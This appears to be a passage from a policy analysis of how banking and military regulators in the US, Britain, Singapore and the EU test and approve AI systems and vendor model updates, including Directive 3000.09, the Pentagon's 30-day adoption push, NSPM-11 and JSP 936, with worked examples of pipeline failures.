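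The Act makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud, so neither vendor's product in the fraud pipeline would be high-risk. That could change if the team that sets credit limits became what Sculley and colleagues call an undeclared consumer of vendor A's fraud scores. The bank would then be using the scores to help assess creditworthiness. By changing the product's purpose, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, for a model it cannot inspect.

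### Who must check the whole pipeline

The table applies these regimes to the two vendors' products and the rules between them.

| Regime | Vendor A's score | The bank's thresholds | Vendor B's agent | Responsibility for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 26-2 | A model to validate and monitor | Not a model | Excluded | The bank, through its general risk management |
| United States, OCC framework | Mainly left to SR 26-2 | Relevant as part of the system the agent works in | Main subject | The bank, though examiners decide what to ask |
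| Britain, SS1/23 | A model to validate and monitor | Covered if complex and important | Probably a model | The bank, with a senior manager accountable for the framework |
| Singapore, draft guidelines | AI to list and rate | Relevant to how the AI is used | AI to list and rate | The bank's board and senior management |
| European Union, AI Act | Exempt from the high-risk duties | Not AI if people wrote the rules | Exempt if it only detects fraud | Nobody under the high-risk duties; the bank under other financial rules |

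All of these regimes hold the bank responsible, which is reasonable because only the bank can see all three components at work. Neither vendor has a clear duty to test its product with the other's, and no regime specifically requires the bank to run the whole pipeline after each vendor's update and compare the final decisions. Britain's comes closest to giving someone an incentive to run that test, because a named manager has to answer for the framework.

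The bank could easily test an update before accepting it. It could keep 100,000 past payments that customers had time to dispute but did not, and run them through a copy of the pipeline. The agent would wrongly block about 10 of them with the old version of vendor A's model and about 50 with the new one. A count of 10 usually varies by only about 3 by chance, so the bank would discover the problem before any customer did. The bank would need advance notice of the update and access to a test version, and it has to negotiate for both in its contracts unless supervisors require vendors to provide them.

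## Military testing and approval of AI in the United States and Britain

An outside agency can examine a bank's AI, but armed forces mostly test and approve their own. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. The closest American equivalent to a bank examiner is the Pentagon's operational test office, whose director reports to the defence secretary and Congress rather than to the programmes being tested.

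American rules are strictest for weapons that choose their own targets. They are much vaguer about software that recommends targets to people, which is closer to what American forces used in Iran. In 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to adopt new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Britain has a single policy for nearly all military AI, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever is responsible for each system's risks.

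### From the developer's tests to monitoring in the field

An example is software that finds rocket launchers in drone video. In developmental tests, the contractor and the programme's engineers run it on images whose contents they already know. They then connect it to the radios, maps and databases it will work with, and check that a correct detection reaches the right screen with the right coordinates. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the whole system in realistic conditions, ideally against a unit trying to hide its launchers. Once the system is in the field, the programme watches for failures and for changes in enemy behaviour.

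Several Pentagon offices share this work. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, assigns the responsibilities for weapons. The armed services design and test their own systems. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, while the operational test office sets standards for realistic tests and approves the test plans of major programmes. The Pentagon's AI office issues guidance on testing AI components and works with the under secretary and the operational test office on shared tools.

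The AI office's test frameworks separately cover the model, its integration with other systems, its use by people and its performance in operations, because a model can do well in the first and badly in the rest. The office has also released JATIC, a set of free software tools that measure, for example, how well an image model handles blurred or altered pictures. Such tools are much easier to write for a single model than for a pipeline, because they can compare the model's answers with a labelled set of images, and no such set exists for a commander's decision.

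In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. The services still run their own tests, but fewer people outside the programmes can now question the plans or the results. After the Patriot losses, the office had pointed out that testers had only one suitable simulator and so could not test batteries together.

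### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

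Some autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior review on top of the usual checks, according to War on the Rocks. The Pentagon's policy chief, its head of research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research and engineering. The reviewers have to verify, among other things, that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that somebody will monitor changes in its data inputs and use. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases.

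The table applies the directive to four systems.

| System | Likely classification | Two senior reviews | Testing required by the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks launchers by itself | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base from missiles | Autonomous, supervised by an operator | No, because of an exemption for local defence | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No | Yes |
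| Software that ranks possible targets for an analyst | Unclear | No | Only if it counts as part of a weapon system |

The exemption for Patriot covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption is reasonable for ballistic missiles. But a system's classification depends on its intended use, and Patriot's mistakes in 2003 involved aircraft that it was never supposed to engage.

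The directive's testing rules apply even to weapons that skip the senior reviews, and they address some of the problems with pipelines. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which includes interactions that component tests miss. After the first operational tests, any further change requires suitable new tests to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. If a change affects how the system moves between operating states, such as from searching to attacking, the whole system may need new operational tests.

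### Software that recommends targets

Maven, which collects intelligence and passes proposed targets to people for approval, does not fit clearly into any of these categories. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes cueing possible targets to operators and prioritizing selected targets. If Maven counts as part of such a system, the testing rules apply to it but the senior reviews do not. However, the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it would not apply to Maven at all if Maven is considered an information system that provides information to weapon systems.

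The distinction between recommending and selecting is also less clear in practice. A commander who spends an hour on each target and rejects a third of the software's suggestions is plainly selecting targets. But the software is in effect selecting them if the commander approves one every 86 seconds, the average rate of strikes on the first day in Iran, and rejects none. The directive would classify both arrangements the same way, because an operator formally retains the decision.

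*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive to drones and munitions even though the important decisions are moving into the software that commands them. It proposes that any software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon, whether or not it is inside a munition. This would close a gap for future systems, but it would not cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it, because a person still approves each target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, partly because people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

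A better test for recommendation software would be how much its users rely on it. More testing of the missile would not have saved the Minab school, because the errors were in the database and the review of the target, and the directive barely addresses either.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defence Secretary Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego 2026). By early December no revised version appeared to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

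### The 30-day target

The order to revise the directive followed a broader push to adopt AI quickly. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. Hegseth, who signed it, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The strategy tells the AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth said that "we are blowing up these barriers" and that the department now treats them as operational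 risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board can waive department policies, including Directive 3000.09 and most rules on testing new versions of software already in use. It cannot waive federal law, which requires operational tests of major weapons programmes before full production. Congress could protect some of the tests that only policy now requires by writing them into law.

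The strategy also calls for modular systems in which the department can swap components "at commercial velocity", with interfaces documented well enough that other firms can connect their products without the main contractor's help. This should make the department less dependent on one supplier. But the main contractor has traditionally assembled and tested the whole system, including the connections between components, and the strategy does not specify who would take over that job. A matching interface means only that a new model can exchange data with the old software. The other components may still behave differently once the model changes, as the CACE principle implies.

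The strategy also requires the AI office to track how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and effect. None of these measures is an error rate, and a tool that analysts use all day and trust too much would score well on at least two of them.

### What the June memorandum added

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. It covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must test, evaluate, validate and verify their AI, and adopt only systems designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

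One clause of the memorandum addresses silent updates. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is stronger than anything in the American guidance for banks, which leaves each bank to negotiate for notice of updates. But the memorandum does not define a material modification, so the same disagreement could arise as over vendor A's update to its fraud score. The clause also does not require testing before approval, so an official can comply with it by approving a new model based on the vendor's own results.

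The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to produce a joint strategy for assurance and to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also called for a roadmap that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry are among the critics who think these plans came in the wrong order. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), they accept that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but argue that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. They overstate the case against the memorandum in places. It does name the officials responsible for the test methods, the defence secretary (acting through the head of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence. The one-month deadline for new models comes from the January strategy and does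 not appear in the memorandum's public text. Their point about money is fair, since the memorandum provides none.

Their best evidence is about workload. On 1 May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to match. If each vendor releases a new model every three months, the department has

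8 × 4 = 32 models a year

to assess, or one every 11 days. At least two evaluations would usually be under way at once, even if each took the full 30 days. Having eight vendors does reduce the harm if one of them withdraws or fails. But the savings in testing are small, because results for one company's model reveal little about another's.

The Pentagon set July as the deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's seven leading AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and has not said how the projects are going.

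### How delay and haste can both cost lives

Slow approval can cause harm. If a new model is better at spotting outdated targets, every week of delay means more strikes that rely on the old one. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 targets are out of date, that the current model catches half of these, and that its replacement would catch nine in ten. Kane and Chaudhry give a total of 13,000 strikes for the 38 days of the Iran campaign. On these assumptions, 130 targets would have been out of date. The current model would have missed 65 of them and the replacement 13, so the replacement would have prevented 52 mistaken strikes. If the strikes were evenly spread, a 30-day delay at the start would have allowed about 41 of those 52 to happen.

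By the same calculation, if the new model caught only one outdated target in ten, adopting it immediately would have added 52 mistaken strikes. Nobody can tell from a model's release date whether it is better or worse than the old one, so it needs to be tested. For a difference this large, 100 old files with known answers would be plenty.

CSIS argues more broadly for speed, saying that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. It recommends that American forces experiment now, in their own exercises, and systematically evaluate how the software behaves and where it fails. This is a good argument for testing earlier and more often, but a much weaker one for waiving tests, because an army learns little from mistakes it does not measure.

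Kane and Chaudhry add that untested models may go unused. Operators who don't know how a model fails may come to distrust it and bypass it. They may also trust it too much, since a language model's wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Either way, the department would have a new model in service within 30 days without getting the benefit it wanted.

Speed therefore conflicts with testing most when failures are rare. A team can find large, common faults in a few days if it has prepared the test files in advance. But it would need about 30,000 summaries without an invented coordinate to show with 95% confidence that a model invents one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries. A guard would be quicker than a test for that fault, because simple software can check that every coordinate in a summary also appears in the original file.

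### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's policy explicitly covers recommendation software. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to AI from personnel systems to autonomous vehicles. Its examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance images and tools that help commanders choose a course of action. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk uses of ordinary office tools. It defines software to include operating procedures and "all relevant data", so a targeting database that feeds an AI tool would be hard to exclude from the policy.

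In Britain, responsibility rests mainly with risk owners, the people who answer for what might go wrong with a system. They must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence for it is adequate. The heads of the ministry's main organisations issue directions and can delegate authority to Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their organisations apply the policy. If an AI component carries a major risk or worse, the project should record why it chose AI over an existing technology and get agreement at a suitable level. The level of approval depends more on the risk in Britain than in the United States, where three named officials must approve certain autonomous weapons.

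JSP 936 sets no fixed standard of evidence. Confidence in a system must be "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it", so a tool that suggests targets needs more evidence than one that sorts job applications, but two risk owners could reasonably disagree about how much more. The 2025 American framework for assurance cases also sets no fixed standard. JSP 936 distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, and a project that cannot comply has to assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry described much of the policy as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

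Some of the policy's advice would have been useful at Minab. It warns that errors in digital systems can be subtle, since their output goes to a person and does not directly move a machine. When AI advises an operator, the project should identify other sources of information and where they came from, to understand how much the AI may influence the decision, and include that influence in the risk analysis of the whole system. For the school, the search for other sources could have led to its website. But the policy recommends this search and does not require it, so hurried staff could skip it.

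The policy treats changes similarly. One of its five ethical principles requires those responsible to reduce the risk of harm as systems "learn, change or are redeployed". According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a later handbook from Britain's Defence AI Centre also states that risks change over time and need continuous management. In practice, a risk owner has to decide after each change whether the old evidence still applies.

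### A new language model in a fielded system

Suppose a targeting staff uses a language model to summarise each target's file before an analyst reviews it. The vendor replaces the model with a version that makes fewer factual mistakes and writes shorter summaries, partly by leaving out dates. The old model omitted the date of the evidence from 5% of summaries, and the new one omits it from 40%.

Analysts who see an old date usually check for newer images, so they miss only 20% of outdated files. Analysts who don't see the date miss 90%. The table shows what happens to 100 outdated files.

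| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Files with the date in the summary | 95 | 60 |
| Missed by analysts despite the date | 19 | 12 |
| Files without the date | 5 | 40 |
| Missed by analysts without the date | 4.5 | 36 |
| Total missed | 23.5 | 48 |

The replacement doubles the number of missed files. The vendor's tests would show an improvement, because each statement in the new summaries is more likely to be true. An integration test would confirm that the summaries appear in the right window. The fault shows up only when analysts use the whole system on a set of files, some of which are outdated.

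That test would take 20 analysts about a day, at ten minutes a file. The staff could mix 100 outdated files with 400 current ones and have analysts review all 500 with each model, with no analyst seeing the same file twice. A difference of 24 missed files is nearly four times what chance would typically produce. Because a fifth of the files are outdated, the analysts might be more alert than usual, so the test would be better for comparing the two models than for predicting how many mistakes analysts would make in a war.

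An American instruction on military software that took effect in September 2026 could also apply here. It requires each part of the department to set risk requirements for its AI, verify before deployment that performance benchmarks are sufficient, and monitor them in use. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that teams must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test software. The next table assumes that the department treats the new model as a new deployment.

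| Test or approval | Directive 3000.09, if it applies | Other American rules of 2026 | Britain's JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the new model | Required | Required, against benchmarks the user organisation chooses | Needed if the old evidence is no longer adequate |
| Tests of the integrated system | Required where the change could affect critical safety features | Left to the user organisation | Left to the risk owner |
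| Tests with analysts | Possible, as the operational test office directs | Left to the user organisation | Left to the risk owner |
| Monitoring after the change | Required | Required for the benchmarks | Required in some form, since evidence must stay adequate |
| Approval | No senior review for software that only recommends | Government approval if the change is material | Risk owner's judgement |

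None of the rules in the table requires the test with analysts in every case. Directive 3000.09 comes closest, but it may not apply to this kind of software. The September instruction would certainly lead to some testing, but the new model would pass if the test were a benchmark for factual accuracy. The British risk owner has the clearest duty to consider how summaries influence analysts, but also the most freedom to decide that the vendor's results are enough.

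The simplest improvement would be a standing rule that any new model in a targeting system must go through a short test with analysts, on files the vendor has never seen. Preparing the files is the expensive part, but staff could reuse most of them for the next model. The test would also fit within the 30-day target, so supporters of the rule would not have to win the argument about speed first.

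### What outsiders can check

Secrecy makes it hard to find out whether anyone runs such a test. There are good reasons to classify some results, since an enemy who knew which disguises fool a detector would use them. But secrecy also covers matters of little use to an enemy. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and agencies may also classify parts of the standard test methods. In Britain, the risk assessment toolkit in the second part of JSP 936 is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a training tool made with Dstl. The published first part replaces references to other rules with the words "extant internal policy", so readers often cannot tell what a requirement involves.

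The Pentagon has recently become less open about who is responsible for its AI. In November it renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, following the same executive order that changed the bank examiners' vocabulary. The office's new website lists only its head and his deputy. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that officials declined to confirm who runs Maven, and that an anonymous source said the army colonel who had been its director had left the role. Maven had become a formal Pentagon programme only in March. Britain has become slightly more open. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) publicly reports on the work of its Responsible AI Senior Officers, though it is not an independent check because it comes from the officials in charge.

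Outsiders with security clearances, such as congressional staff, could examine full test results. The public could learn something from knowing how many models the department replaced in fielded systems in a year, how many of those it tested with real users, and how many it rejected. An enemy could do little with those numbers. If the department had replaced 30 models, tested two with analysts and rejected none, Congress could ask why it tested so few and rejected none.
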